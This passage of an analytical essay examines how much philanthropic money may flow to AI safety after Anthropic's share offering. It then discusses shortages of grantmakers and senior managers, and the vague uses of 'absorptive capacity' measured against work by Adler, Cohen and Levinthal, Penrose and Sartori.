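Kaufman warned that Anthropic could fail, or that its employees might prefer other causes. At the time, a prediction market forecast that the company would go public around June 2027, and Kaufman assumed a valuation of $300 billion. The offering came seven months earlier than forecast, at five times that valuation. But most employees have to wait until spring to give away most of their shares, so donors who accept the argument have a few months to act on it.

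### How much money is coming

In May, Ransohoff (2026), who works at the payments company Stripe, made the best-known estimate in *The third wave of American philanthropy*. Ransohoff counted $370 billion, made up of $220 billion for the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI, $90 billion for the Anthropic founders' pledges and $60 billion for Anthropic employees' giving. If the owners spend 10% of this a year, charities will get $37 billion a year. If the companies double in value and the owners spend 15%, charities will get around $100 billion a year.

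At the price of the November share offering, the founders' pledge is worth $112 billion, up from the $37.8 billion that Transformer calculated in March. The pledge's value has risen less since Ransohoff's estimate than Anthropic's valuation has, because Ransohoff assumed that the founders own about 13% of the company, while the $112 billion figure implies about 9%. Pollard reports that Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a new public benefit fund, which would be worth about $75 billion at the offering's $1.5 trillion valuation. With these two changes, and the OpenAI and employee figures left as they were, Ransohoff's total becomes $467 billion.

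The rate of giving matters even more than the total. The table shows yearly giving at four rates.

| Money set aside for charity | 1.2% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 15% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $370 billion (Ransohoff's estimate in May) | $4 billion | $19 billion | $37 billion | $56 billion |
| $467 billion (adjusted for the offering) | $6 billion | $23 billion | $47 billion | $70 billion |
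| $740 billion (twice the May estimate) | $9 billion | $37 billion | $74 billion | $111 billion |

The lowest rate comes from *The Absorption Problem* (Allardice, 2026), by the chief executive of GiveDirectly. He says the very rich usually give away about 1.2% of their assets a year, though he expects these donors to give a larger share. That rate may be too low here because it is a share of people's entire fortunes, whereas Ransohoff counted only money meant for charity. The 5% rate is roughly what American private foundations must pay out.

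In a July discussion published by Asterisk, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, thought $400 billion in assets and a 10% rate were reasonable guesses, but stressed that a very wide range of outcomes was possible. The political theorist Rob Reich worried that many donors would leave their money in donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money on. Berger replied that these accounts pay out around 20% a year on average. Reich answered that, even with that average, some accounts can sit untouched for a lifetime.

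The pledged money is also uncertain. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, points out that the founders can change their minds, and that all of Anthropic's giving depends on its share price, including a scheme that matches employees' gifts by up to three to one. If the shares lost half their value, the founders' pledge would be worth $56 billion. Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, reports that the company has already shown prospective investors a large non-cash expense related to charity.

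These sums cover every cause. For AI safety alone, the firmest figure is Coefficient's current spending. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, expected Coefficient to make about $1 billion of AI grants in 2026 from Good Ventures (Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation), plus more from other donors it advises. This fits fairly well with the LessWrong estimate of Coefficient's giving.

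Muehlhauser also wrote that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, some of it as investments. Even $20 billion over five years would be $4 billion a year, two and a half times the LessWrong post's estimate of $1.6 billion from all philanthropists in 2026. But the early sums may be much smaller. The OpenAI Foundation has promised to give $1 billion this year across all its causes, less than half a percent of Ransohoff's figure for its stake.

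### Too few people to give it away

Muehlhauser, who makes AI grants at Coefficient and was writing to recruit more grantmakers, argues that money is delayed before it reaches any charity because too few people can find and check projects. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Without that hire, the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

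The $30 million figure is close to Coefficient's current average. In March, its capacity-building team, which tries to bring more talented people into the field, had 11 staff, about a third of its AI grantmakers. That suggests a total of around 33, each directing about $30 million of the $1 billion. But an additional grantmaker might not add the same amount. Coefficient's technical safety team provides better evidence. It roughly tripled its staff while its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to $140 million in 2025, and one of its grantmakers judged that the grants did about as much good per dollar as before. This is what you'd expect if staff were the limit, although the number of good applicants may also have grown.

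Some grants take much more work than others. Coefficient can approve an application or renew a grant, or it can look for a gap in the field and recruit someone to start an organization that fills it. Muehlhauser wrote that Coefficient has moved toward recruiting founders, which takes far more staff time per dollar, and had to close one of its calls for applications to do so. Whether grantmakers are in short supply therefore depends partly on what a funder asks them to do. Founders are scarce too, but Muehlhauser thought grantmakers could find more of them if they had time to search.

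The capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, partly to increase the supply of such people. In 2023, it surveyed 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. About 60% named a program or organization the team funded among the four biggest influences on their careers. This suggests that money can enlarge the field, though the survey didn't cover people who attended the same programs and went into other work.

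A commenter who had worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund found Muehlhauser's account puzzling. The commenter could name five organizations that could each "absorb an extra $10 million" and do more good than harm with it. If so, Coefficient could give away $50 million without hiring anyone.

Muehlhauser wouldn't discuss particular groups, but gave several reasons why a good organization might still be short of money. It may want to depend less on Coefficient, but other donors' money is scarcer. It may have good uses for more money that fall below Coefficient's bar. It may have found room for more funding only recently, and Coefficient can't check every grantee's new claims every few months. Or it may be waiting in the queue.

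Only the funding bar is a limit on absorption in Adler's sense. The queue and the unchecked claims result from a shortage of grantmakers' time, and an organization that wants other donors might gladly absorb their money. The commenter also used a much lower bar than Coefficient's, which any grant that does slightly more good than harm would clear. The commenter and Coefficient could therefore agree on every fact about the five organizations and still disagree about whether those organizations can absorb $50 million.

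Another commenter doubted that grantmakers were scarce. By a rough count, AI safety had 1,400 workers and 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers per grantmaker, which didn't sound unmanageable. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that the count of workers was probably too low, and that it was better to compare the number of grantmakers with the number of people who *could* work in the field if paid. The commenter answered that this might include nearly everyone. By that standard, it is hard to see how a field could have enough grantmakers.

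If funders have plenty of money but few strong applicants, hiring more people to read applications won't achieve much. The value of another grantmaker then depends on whether grantmakers can create good organizations that wouldn't otherwise exist. Muehlhauser reported strong success with this but gave no figures, and some readers understandably wanted more evidence.

A funder can also give away more money by investigating each grant less. One participant in the discussion thought AI safety funders were already investigating grants less rigorously than a year earlier. Investigating less is different from lowering the funding bar, because a funder can require the same expected benefit but accept less evidence for it, and so make more mistakes. Others would spread the work by letting specialists give away small budgets in their own fields, or by offering prizes so that funders can judge finished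 work instead of proposals. Prizes work better for a well-defined tool or dataset than for research whose results nobody can specify in advance.

### Charities that cannot grow fast enough

Ransohoff thought the main shortage was of organizations. American charities already receive about $600 billion a year, and Ransohoff thought they could probably absorb another $50 billion "without much trouble," but doubted whether these donors would find $50 billion worth of projects they liked. Spending that much would take 100 organizations the size of GiveWell, or 5,000 the size of the Institute for Progress, a think tank that spends about $10 million a year.

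Critics of the essay objected that the United States has about 1.5 million charities, most of them small. Fifty billion dollars would pay for 200,000 grants of $250,000, or one for roughly every eight charities. The objection is right if "absorb" means receiving money and doing something useful with it. Ransohoff set a higher bar, which was to satisfy a particular group of donors, but didn't put a number on it.

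Allardice drew the distinction most clearly, writing that "can this absorb money" and "will more money help" are different questions. A museum endowment can absorb any sum indefinitely because donors ask so little of it. Allardice wanted programs that could use more than $500 million a year cost-effectively, but didn't say how cost-effective they would have to be. He thought estimates of room for more funding were a good start but rarely help anyone discover or build programs of that size.

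Some programs cannot use such sums because of the problem they address. The Against Malaria Foundation pays for bed nets and spends roughly $100 to $150 million a year. It estimates the worldwide funding gap for distributing nets at hundreds of millions of dollars a year rather than billions. According to Allardice, the number of suitable places, the malaria season and the work of handing out nets set the upper limit, and more money cannot quickly change them.

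Other programs lose their effect as they grow. In a trial in Kenya, a nonprofit hired contract teachers and raised test scores by about 0.18 standard deviations. When the government ran the same program nationally, researchers could detect no effect. The government had no trouble spending the money, so anyone who judged its capacity by spending alone would have called the program a success. Allardice also cited the economist John List's estimate that between 50% and 90% of programs lose much of their measured effect at scale.

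Growing quickly also causes problems. In 2020, GiveDirectly grew from delivering $40 million a year to about $250 million. Allardice wrote that this "nearly broke us", exhausted many of the staff and involved risks that he wouldn't take again. In Uganda, where GiveDirectly had neglected its relations with the government, officials shut it down after rumors that its cash was buying votes, and it took two years to recover. Opening in a new country takes one to two years even when nothing goes wrong.

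Allardice concluded that the good a charity can do with more money depends on the lower of two limits: how far its program can grow, and how much growth its organization can manage. If the program could use $1 billion well but the managers can handle only $100 million, the limit is $100 million, and a better program won't raise it. Allardice acknowledged that he has an interest in this argument, because his charity delivers cash transfers, which he believes can grow unusually far.

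In the discussion under Fairless's post, someone writing for GiveDirectly estimated that it could absorb about $1 billion over the following 12 months. That is four times what it delivered in 2020, a year that nearly overwhelmed it. GiveDirectly may be much better prepared now, but the commenter didn't give a funding bar or explain the drawbacks of delivering money faster.

Such figures can change quickly, as GiveWell's did this year. Many people had assumed that it couldn't direct much more than $500 to $600 million in 2026. Coefficient then committed $1 billion to it, and GiveWell roughly doubled its plans. A GiveWell employee, writing in a personal capacity, concluded that outsiders shouldn't try to guess its absorptive capacity. A skeptic replied that GiveWell hadn't spent the money yet, and had granted less than it received in 2021, 2022 and 2023. Even if GiveWell spends the full $1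 billion, its capacity at its old cost-effectiveness bar will have grown only if the new projects do as much good per dollar as the ones it would have funded anyway.

Fairless thought people were preparing for new money that would probably amount to much less than they hoped. He also didn't think global health as a whole had an absorption problem. Particular charities might be unable to grow, and funders might be slow to hand out money, but large programs such as vaccination could use much more. He made an exception for animal welfare, which has fewer organizations and less evidence about what works. If the money doesn't come, charities that hired in expectation of it will have to lay people off, so Fairless advised them to favor plans they can reverse. One charity leader replied that donors had asked three times in six months whether the charity could take several million dollars more right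 away.

### Where the word came from

These writers often use different words for similar ideas. Kaufman wrote about "capacity" and never used "absorb". Muehlhauser's post was about bottlenecks, and the word "absorb" came from the commenter. Ransohoff used the verb, and Allardice turned it into a noun. Hughes-Smith then used the noun and credited Allardice. The phrase "absorptive capacity" appears in the argument about GiveWell and in replies to Ransohoff's essay. The GiveWell employee remarked that people use the phrase in many ways. The foreword to Adler's paper contained a complaint about the same thing some sixty years earlier.

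People use "absorb" so broadly when they talk about money that it is hard to know what they mean from the verb alone. Transformer wrote that advisory groups such as Longview Philanthropy were well placed to absorb donations, although these groups pass money on to others. In the Asterisk discussion, Reich complained that donor-advised funds "absorb potential philanthropic capital without producing any corresponding social benefit", which is close to the opposite of what Allardice wants charities to do.

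Kaufman, Muehlhauser, Allardice and Fairless cite neither Cohen and Levinthal nor the aid economists. Kaufman drew on his experience running a program. Allardice drew on his own experience, on List, on LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman's advice to put speed before efficiency, and on consultant Chris Zook's warning that growth makes companies complicated. None of this concerns how an organization learns from outsiders.

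The phrase may have reached effective altruists through global health, since aid workers were already using it for shortages of nurses and warehouses when Clemens and Radelet wrote in 2003. That seems more likely than management research as the source, but it is a guess. Many of the problems the funders describe resemble Adler's list of co-operant factors, especially the shortages of managers and of people who can judge projects. But anyone who has tried to spend a lot of money quickly could list similar problems without having read Adler.

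## What would it mean for an organization to absorb people?

People in AI safety talk about absorbing staff as well as money. In 2023, people often complained that organizations were growing too slowly to take in all the able people who wanted to join, and some founders gave this as a reason to start new organizations. By 2026, people more often complained that organizations had too few experienced staff to manage and train newcomers.

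### Applicants, places and staff

Some of the best figures on applicants come from MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) reports 2,203 applications for its summer program and 126 offers, an acceptance rate of 5.7%. Pivotal, a similar program, usually accepts around 3%.

These rates make places look scarcer than they are, because people can apply to several programs. Suppose the same 1,000 people apply to five programs with 30 places each. Each program accepts 3% of its applicants, but 15% of the people get a place somewhere.

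Acceptance rates also don't show how many of the rejected applicants could have done the work. MATS's final stage gives a better idea. Its mentors ranked 189 applicants, of whom 126 got offers and 63 went on a waiting list. If everyone the mentors ranked was good enough, MATS could have filled 50% more places. But *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field have written about hiring, reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. Those programs may lack applicants who meet their standard, or may fail to spot them, since staff with thousands of applications to read can't spend long on each.

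The review expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. That is about twice the field's entire staff in 2025, which *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates at the equivalent of 1,100 full-time workers, about 600 of them technical. The total in 2022 was 400. The staff estimate may be too low, because a commenter thought it left out dozens of organizations, and the number of fellows may be too high, because anyone who completes two fellowships in a year may be counted twice. Even so, if 1,000 of this year's fellows took full-time jobs in the field, it would nearly double from its 2025 size, whereas it grew by about 40% a year from 2022 to 2025.

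Organizations mostly struggle to fill jobs that these fellows didn't train for. In *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (January 2026), the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours called research management a substantial bottleneck. Research managers help researchers plan and finish projects, so they need to know the field and be good with people. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* describes two surveys in which organizations had the most trouble hiring for senior management and operations, such as chief operating officers and chiefs of staff. 80,000 Hours also knows of one nonprofit that plans to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 in a year.

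MATS gives the clearest explanation of the shortage, based on 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Even when organizations have money to hire more junior researchers, they lack "the capacity to absorb and develop" them, because each senior researcher can mentor only a few before the mentoring suffers. They therefore look for people who need hardly any supervision, which makes it harder for juniors to get the experience that would make them senior.

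These accounts agree, but they aren't independent. 80,000 Hours' January article drew on a conversation with Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS. Kidd also guided MATS's report on its interviews, and the review warns that its own account relies heavily on Kidd and MATS. MATS trains people for the field, so it has an interest in the field needing them. Its report gives impressions from interviews, not counts of vacancies. The review also found no solid data on whether AI safety has too few leaders or founders. It suggests a shortage of leaders may be hard to see, because a researcher may take over an organization out of duty when nobody else will. The shortage of senior staff is plausible, and many people in the field report it, but its size is unknown.

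### Hiring as a way to buy knowledge

Cohen and Levinthal discussed hiring for a different reason, as a possible way to buy absorptive capacity. They had doubts about this, and about using consultants or acquiring other companies, mainly when the firm has to combine the new knowledge closely with its other activities, as in product development. The firm then needs scientists and engineers who are good at their subject and also know the firm's particular needs, procedures and outside contacts. Cohen and Levinthal quoted a defense of AT&T's decision to keep its research laboratory, Bell Labs, inside the company, which argued that useful research had to come from people who understood both the latest technology and the telephone system's problems.

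In this theory, a firm absorbs knowledge, and hiring people is one way to get it. Suppose a maker of power tools hires a battery chemist. The hire works if the firm's designers start using what the chemist knows. If the chemist settles in and does good routine work, but nobody else learns anything about batteries, the firm has gained a useful employee and very little absorptive capacity. Someone who talks of absorbing people into AI safety would probably count both outcomes as successes.

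Cohen and Levinthal cited Lee and Allen (1982), *Integrating New Technical Staff*, to show that integrating new staff takes time. An earlier working paper, Lee and Allen (1981), *Organizational Integration of New Technical Staff*, describes the study in detail. It took place at the research laboratory of a large American chemical company. On randomly chosen days over 15 weeks, Lee and Allen gave the technical staff a list of their colleagues and asked them to check off everyone they had discussed a technical subject with that day. They then compared 68 people who had been there for less than two years with 175 veterans.

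| Average technical contacts per week | Newcomers | Veterans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With colleagues in the laboratory | 24.8 | 29.4 |
| With other parts of the company | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| With people outside the company | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The overall gap inside the laboratory was modest and just short of statistical significance, but it was much larger for some kinds of contact. Newcomers talked to people in their own division about as much as veterans did. But those developing new products or processes had less than a third as many contacts with the laboratory's other divisions, and also talked less with the marketing staff. Newcomers in general published more than veterans, so they probably had knowledge to share. As Cohen and Levinthal would expect, their difficulty was getting it to other parts of the company.

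Lee and Allen studied only one laboratory, and they compared different people at one time instead of following newcomers as they settled in. They also measured conversations rather than useful work. But they cite two older studies that suggest a similar delay. Gerstberger found that new technical employees took about two years to become part of an organization's network of contacts. Pelz and Andrews found that people were most creative in their first three years but most useful only after at least four or five. If the nonprofit doubles its staff as planned, at least half of its people will have been there for less than a year.

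### What recruits bring with them

Researchers have since used patents to study what firms learn from the people they hire. Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Learning-by-Hiring*, followed engineers who moved from American firms to foreign ones. Hiring was more likely to transfer knowledge if the new employer was less bound by its own past work, if the engineer's expertise was far from what the firm already knew, and if the engineer worked outside the firm's core technologies. In a companion study, Song and colleagues found that engineers who moved from the United States to semiconductor firms in Korea and Taiwan built on their former employers' knowledge.

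The finding about distant expertise seems to conflict with Cohen and Levinthal's view that people learn best when new material is close to what they know. One explanation is that a firm has little to learn from a recruit who knows what its staff already know. Another is that the engineers with distant expertise went on using their own knowledge, and the rest of the firm didn't learn much from them either. The research compared what the engineers built on with what their new colleagues built on, so it couldn't rule out the second explanation.

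Singh and Agrawal (2010), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, tried to find out who was using the ideas. They took 3,976 patents by inventors who later changed firms and paired each with a similar patent by an inventor who stayed. They counted how often the hiring firm cited each patent before and after the move. Firms were already citing their future recruits' patents more than the comparison patents, so without the earlier counts, Singh and Agrawal would have attributed that existing difference to the move.

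After the move, the firm's use of the recruit's earlier inventions rose by about 202%, or 219% in the published version of *Recruiting for Ideas* (2011). For every 100 patents on those inventions, the firm's citations rose from 1.4 to about 4 a year. Almost half of the increase came from recruits citing their own earlier work, and only a third came from colleagues who hadn't collaborated with the recruit. Singh and Agrawal had expected the recruit's share to shrink as the rest of the firm learned, but it stayed high for years.

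A firm that hires an expert therefore gains the use of the expert's ideas, but it may lose many of them if the expert leaves. Singh and Agrawal point out that this gives recruits bargaining power, so they may keep much of the benefit as higher pay. The evidence is limited because patent examiners add some of the citations, and a firm may hire someone because it is already moving into their field. But it supports Cohen and Levinthal's doubt that a firm can quickly buy absorptive capacity, because hiring an expert doesn't ensure that anyone else at the firm will learn what the expert knows.

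### Penrose's limit on growth

Edith Penrose's 1959 theory treats people as something a firm takes in, much as the AI safety claim does. Tan and Mahoney (2007), in *The Dynamics of Japanese Firm Growth in U.S. Industries*, explain that a firm needs managers who know it from the inside to plan and carry out an expansion. These managers work as a team, and even a very able outsider needs to work with them for a while before being much use. Newcomers have to learn what Penrose called "the best way of doing things" in their particular circumstances, and they learn much of it from the existing managers. Those managers' time therefore limits both how much the firm can expand now and how quickly it can develop more managers.

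This limits how fast a firm can grow, but not how big it can get. Once a new project is running smoothly, it takes less of the managers' time, and by then some of the newcomers have become experienced. The firm can then expand again. Penrose thought it would want to, because otherwise it would waste some of its managers' time.

Suppose a research nonprofit has 40 staff, including ten experienced managers. Each manager spends four days a week running the existing work, which leaves one day for bringing in newcomers. Each newcomer takes half a day of a manager's time a week for two years, so the ten managers can bring in 20 at a time. If five of the newcomers have become managers after two years, the nonprofit has 60 staff and 15 managers, and can take on another 30 people. At this rate, its staff doubles about every three and a half years.

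If a nonprofit with 40 staff hires 40 more people at once, its managers must either give the newcomers half the attention they need or neglect the existing work. Fewer of the newcomers learn enough to become managers, so the nonprofit may be unable to grow in the following years. Economists call this the Penrose effect. A firm that grows fast in one period tends to stall in the next.

More money can indirectly give the managers more time if the nonprofit spends it well. If assistants took over one day's work a week from each manager, the managers could bring in 40 newcomers instead of 20. 80,000 Hours makes a similar argument for hiring chiefs of staff, who free up leaders' time, but somebody has to train the chiefs of staff first.

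Tan and Mahoney describe earlier tests of the Penrose effect as supportive but not robust, because the results varied with the firms and the kind of expansion. Two American studies found that firms grew faster by franchising than by opening their own outlets. This fits the theory, because franchisees take on much of the daily management, but they also bring money, which could explain the faster growth too.

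Tan and Mahoney (2003) found that Japanese firms entering American industries generally didn't sustain high employment growth for two periods in a row. This is weak evidence on its own. A company that opens a factory may do most of its hiring at the start, and a firm that has just grown unusually fast will probably grow more slowly next time for many reasons. They also found that fast growth reduced later growth in industries with a lot of tacit knowledge, globalization and unionization. Tacit knowledge should make newcomers slower to train, as Penrose's theory requires, but unions may slow growth for reasons unrelated to managers' time.

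Their 2007 study looked more directly at how firms develop managers. It covered Japanese manufacturers that set up majority-owned operations in the United States between 1978 and 1990. Those that sent more managers and other staff from Japan at the start were more likely to keep growing, as were those with more experience at home. The staff from Japan could teach local recruits how the company worked. But a company that intends to keep expanding may also send more people at the start, so the extra staff may reflect its plans as well as cause its growth. *Reinvestigating Penrose’s growth theory through the lens of upper echelons theory* (2018), a study of Taiwanese manufacturers, still described the effect as relatively little investigated.

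### Does Penrose's theory fit AI safety?

Penrose's theory fits the AI safety claim better than Cohen and Levinthal's. Cohen and Levinthal asked how a recruit's knowledge spreads through the firm. Penrose asked how recruits learn what the firm already knows, which is also what AI safety organizations mostly worry about. 80,000 Hours writes that the field has a lot of tacit knowledge, and that many staff are too busy with urgent problems to spend more time on training. MATS's account of senior researchers who can mentor only a few people each closely resembles Penrose's account of managers.

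MATS's earlier interviews, published in 2024 as *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, also fit. Technical groups with fewer than ten staff wanted people who could run experiments. Groups with 10 to 30 staff wanted them too, but also prioritized managers and good communicators. You'd expect this if founders can oversee everyone themselves only while the group is small.

But in Penrose's theory, managers need experience of one particular firm, while AI safety organizations highly value knowledge of the field, which people can gain elsewhere. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors at a time, so the fellows can learn from senior researchers without joining their staff. An organization that hires one of these fellows, or a manager from another AI safety group, has less to teach them, so it can grow faster than Penrose's theory suggests. When organizations hire managers from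 each other, though, the field as a whole is still just as short of managers.

A field can also grow by adding organizations, which a theory about a single firm doesn't cover. The founders who made this case in 2023 were right that a new organization doesn't have to wait for an existing one's managers to have time, but it does need its own leaders. According to the review, MATS reports that about 10% of its alumni from before 2025 have founded AI safety organizations. The review's author guesses that founders start at most a few dozen AI safety organizations a year, and that perhaps only a few of these achieve much.

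Penrose's theory also assumes that a firm can find suitable recruits. According to the review, AI safety jobs in operations and similar work often attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the organization's expectations. The number of people an organization can absorb therefore depends on its hiring standard, much as Adler's estimate of how much capital a country could absorb depended on the lowest acceptable return. Organizations are strict partly because mentors are scarce, and those that cannot supervise people have to hire people who don't need supervision. They also want people who already know the field and share its concerns, which may be why *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that experienced professionals found the field unusually hard to enter.

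Pay may matter too. The review argues that running an AI safety organization often brings no more reward than doing research, despite the added risk and responsibility. 80,000 Hours concedes that people with the right management experience may be able to earn more elsewhere. If higher salaries would attract enough of them, the apparent shortage of people is partly a shortage of money, or a reluctance to spend it on managers. Penrose could reply that even a well-paid outsider needs time to learn how the organization works, but higher pay would at least help the organization hire that person.

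80,000 Hours estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic have each grown their staff by roughly five to ten times since 2023, whereas the AI safety field grew by less than three times between 2022 and 2025. The companies can pay far more and recruit managers from the rest of the technology industry, and they may also have suffered from growing so fast. Still, their growth shows that limits on experienced managers' time don't hold every organization to the same rate of growth. Those limits may well hold back safety nonprofits at their present salaries and hiring standards, but the review reports that one nonprofit, Longview Philanthropy, went from 4 grantmakers to 10 in a year.

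MATS found that a few of the larger organizations clearly had room for more people but couldn't hire them because of internal headcount rules, a limit that has little to do with managers' time.

AI may change how many people these organizations need. The people MATS interviewed expected that within two to five years, organizations would need fewer junior staff to carry out technical tasks and more people who can judge which research is worth doing and direct AI systems to do it. An organization might then get much more done without absorbing many people. But in Penrose's theory, newcomers gain experience by working on the firm's projects alongside its managers. If AI systems do the work that juniors used to learn from, organizations will need another way to train their future managers.

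## What does the loose use hide about the limits on spending?

Someone who says that AI safety can't absorb more money may mean that its managers are overworked, that nobody has read the applications, or that the remaining projects aren't good enough. A donor should respond differently in each case but can't tell from the word "absorb" which one the speaker means. The word may also lead listeners to think that an established theory supports the claim, though that confusion is easier to clear up.

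### A stretched theory or a shared name?

Sartori (1970), in *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics*, described one way a concept can go wrong when people apply it to something new. Political scientists were starting to compare governments all over the world, using words that earlier scholars had developed for Western ones. Many made the old words fit by using them more vaguely, which Sartori called conceptual stretching.

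Sartori explained it with two terms from logic. The extension of a word is the class of things it applies to, and its intension is the properties a thing must have for the word to apply. Anyone can legitimately extend a word to more things by dropping some of those properties, which he called climbing a ladder of abstraction. For example, "civil service" only makes sense in a country with a modern state. "Administration" requires less and so covers more countries, and "staff" covers almost any political arrangement. When people stretch a concept, they apply it to more things without making clear which properties it still requires.

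Sartori tested a concept by asking what it excludes. Some theorists had tried to explain politics by the activity of groups, but they never said what wouldn't count as a group. Researchers therefore couldn't find anything the theory failed to cover, and they learned very little from it.

People can also go wrong without stretching a word's meaning, if they use the word for two different things and then assume that the things are alike. Psychologists call this the jingle fallacy. Suppose two questionnaires are both labelled as measures of self-control, but one is about resisting snacks and the other is about staying calm in arguments. A researcher who averages the two scores is assuming that they measure the same thing because they share a name.

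The funding sense of absorptive capacity is a separate idea that shares a name with Cohen and Levinthal's concept. A stretched version of their concept would keep some of its properties in a vaguer form, but the funding sense keeps almost none, because it isn't about learning, and the main writers in the funding debate don't cite the theory. A donor who thinks that management research supports the funding sense is committing the jingle fallacy, even if the speaker never meant to suggest this. The donor may also overlook Cohen and Levinthal's question of how well an organization learns from outsiders.

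The funding sense is much closer to the investment sense. Adler defined absorptive capacity for countries and financial returns, but his definition can move up Sartori's ladder of abstraction without becoming vague. Absorptive capacity would then be the amount of money a recipient can use in a given period with at least an acceptable level of benefit. This definition covers charities and research fields as well as countries, and excludes spending that does too little good.

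People who name an amount without stating the acceptable level of benefit are using this definition loosely, whether or not they got the word from economists. At the extreme, they treat any unspent money as proof that a field can't absorb more. The claim is then true whenever money is left over, and it doesn't explain why the money wasn't spent.

Putting a number on the claim doesn't fix this. Sartori, who thought his colleagues were too quick to measure, wrote that "we cannot measure unless we know first what it is that we are measuring." Unless a forecaster states a funding bar, nobody can check a claim that a field can absorb $500 million, even though it sounds more precise than a claim that the field can absorb a fair amount.

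### In defense of speaking loosely

"Absorb" is an ordinary English word. People say that a town absorbed a thousand refugees, or that a school can't absorb another class, without needing to cite a theory. Funders can fairly say that they are using the word the same way. Their usage is also close to the older investment sense.

The word is also useful for warning donors. Someone about to give away a fortune may not realize that a charity can suffer from growing too fast, as GiveDirectly did in 2020, and asking "Can they absorb it?" is a quick way to raise the issue.

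A vague word can be the right one when the speaker doesn't know the cause of a problem. A grantmaker can report that money is piling up before finding out why, just as a doctor can report that a patient has a fever before finding out which infection is causing it.

This is a good answer to anyone who accuses funders of borrowing authority from a theory. But donors often act on a claim about absorptive capacity without first finding out what causes the limit.

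### Five explanations for the same unspent money

Suppose donors have $200 million available for a research field this year, but only $100 million gets spent. An observer might say the field's absorptive capacity is $100 million. The table gives five possible explanations, each calling for a different response.

| Explanation | What is happening | What would help | What wouldn't help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
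| Too few managers | Organizations have offers of money but nobody to supervise more staff | Training managers, or backing new organizations that have their own leaders | Hiring more grantmakers |
| Too few grantmakers | Five grantmakers can each handle $20 million a year, and another $100 million of good proposals sits unread | Hiring five more grantmakers, or letting outside specialists approve grants | Training the organizations' managers |
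| Too few good projects | Grantmakers have read every proposal, and the ones they rejected would achieve nothing | Recruiting founders, paying for exploratory work, or giving to another cause | Reading applications faster |
| A high funding bar | The rejected projects would do some good, but less per dollar than the funder requires | Lowering the bar, if the money has no better use | Teaching the rejected groups to manage growth |
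| Too little time | The money arrived in July, and organizations need until next year to hire people | Waiting, or promising the money over several years | Rushing to spend it by December |

If donors blame a shortage of managers when the real shortage is of grantmakers, they may spend a year on management courses while $100 million of good proposals go unread.

If the cause is a high funding bar, there may be nothing to fix, because the funder may have good reason to think the other $100 million will do more good in another field, or in this one later. Saying the field "can't absorb" the money makes the funder's choice sound like a weakness in the field.

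Spending can also have several limits at once, and only the lowest one is visible. Suppose the grantmakers can handle $100 million a year, the organizations' managers can handle $120 million, and good projects could use $180 million. If the funder doubles its number of grantmakers, spending rises by only $20 million, because the managers become the limit. A funder that had expected another $100 million might wrongly conclude that the new grantmakers were bad at their jobs.

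One shortage can also cause another. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser wrote that Coefficient routinely ends its hiring rounds with fewer new grantmakers than it planned. When commenters asked why it didn't hire the runners-up, he replied that Coefficient keeps a high standard for several reasons, one of which is that its managers' time is scarce too. A commenter suggested hiring more managers.

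Coefficient received more than 1,500 applications, according to a rejection email that another commenter later posted. This shows that "too few grantmakers" is an incomplete diagnosis. It doesn't prove that the hiring standard is too high, because many applicants may have been unsuitable. Coefficient might need more applicants, more managers or a lower hiring standard, and an outside donor can't easily tell which.

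### What the word assumes

A research field's absorptive capacity depends on the funding bar, just as a country's depends on the cut-off rate in Adler's schedule. The term "absorptive capacity" makes this limit sound the same for every funder, like the capacity of a bucket.

The bar for funding depends on how rich the donors are. A funder that expects ten times as much money next year should usually lower its bar and accept less benefit per dollar, because it will run out of the best projects sooner. The field's capacity then grows when its donors get richer, even if nothing in the field has changed. Comparing next year's money with this year's capacity may therefore exaggerate the surplus, because the capacity figure assumes this year's bar.

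A figure for one year is also a poor guide to how much a field can use over a longer period. If the field trains managers as it grows, as firms do in Penrose's theory, it might use $100 million this year but $1 billion over five years.

Spending can enlarge a field's capacity by paying for managers, training and grantmakers, so the limit on how much it can absorb isn't fixed. The larger field then needs more money to keep going. *The writing on the wall*, an article about American biomedical research, describes how decades of rising government budgets led institutions to hire more investigators, build more laboratories and make salaries depend more heavily on grants. Researchers then had to compete harder for the money. If donors pay for a field to expand and then lose interest, it could be short of money in five years even if its main shortage today is of managers.

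Finally, the word "absorb" implies that the limit lies with the recipient. People say that the field can't absorb the money even when it would be more accurate to say that donors can't give it away. This wording affects who tries to change. The director of a research group who hears that the field is full may cancel plans to expand when the real problem is a backlog of applications at the funder.

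Some of the donors' limits are legal and administrative, and separate from the work of judging projects. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post pointed out that legal and administrative costs rise roughly with the number of grants, whatever their size, and that grants to individuals or to people abroad can cost more to make. A funder would therefore find it much harder to make a thousand grants of $20,000 than one grant of $20 million, even if all thousand recipients were ready to start.

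Organizations can spend every dollar and achieve little more than before. The picture of a bucket also hides this problem, because it suggests that excess money will overflow where donors can see it.

### When the money goes into pay

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, asked what the US government gets when it spends more on research. Most research spending goes to salaries, and it takes years to train a scientist. So if funding rises suddenly, employers compete for roughly the same number of people, and some of the new money goes to higher pay.

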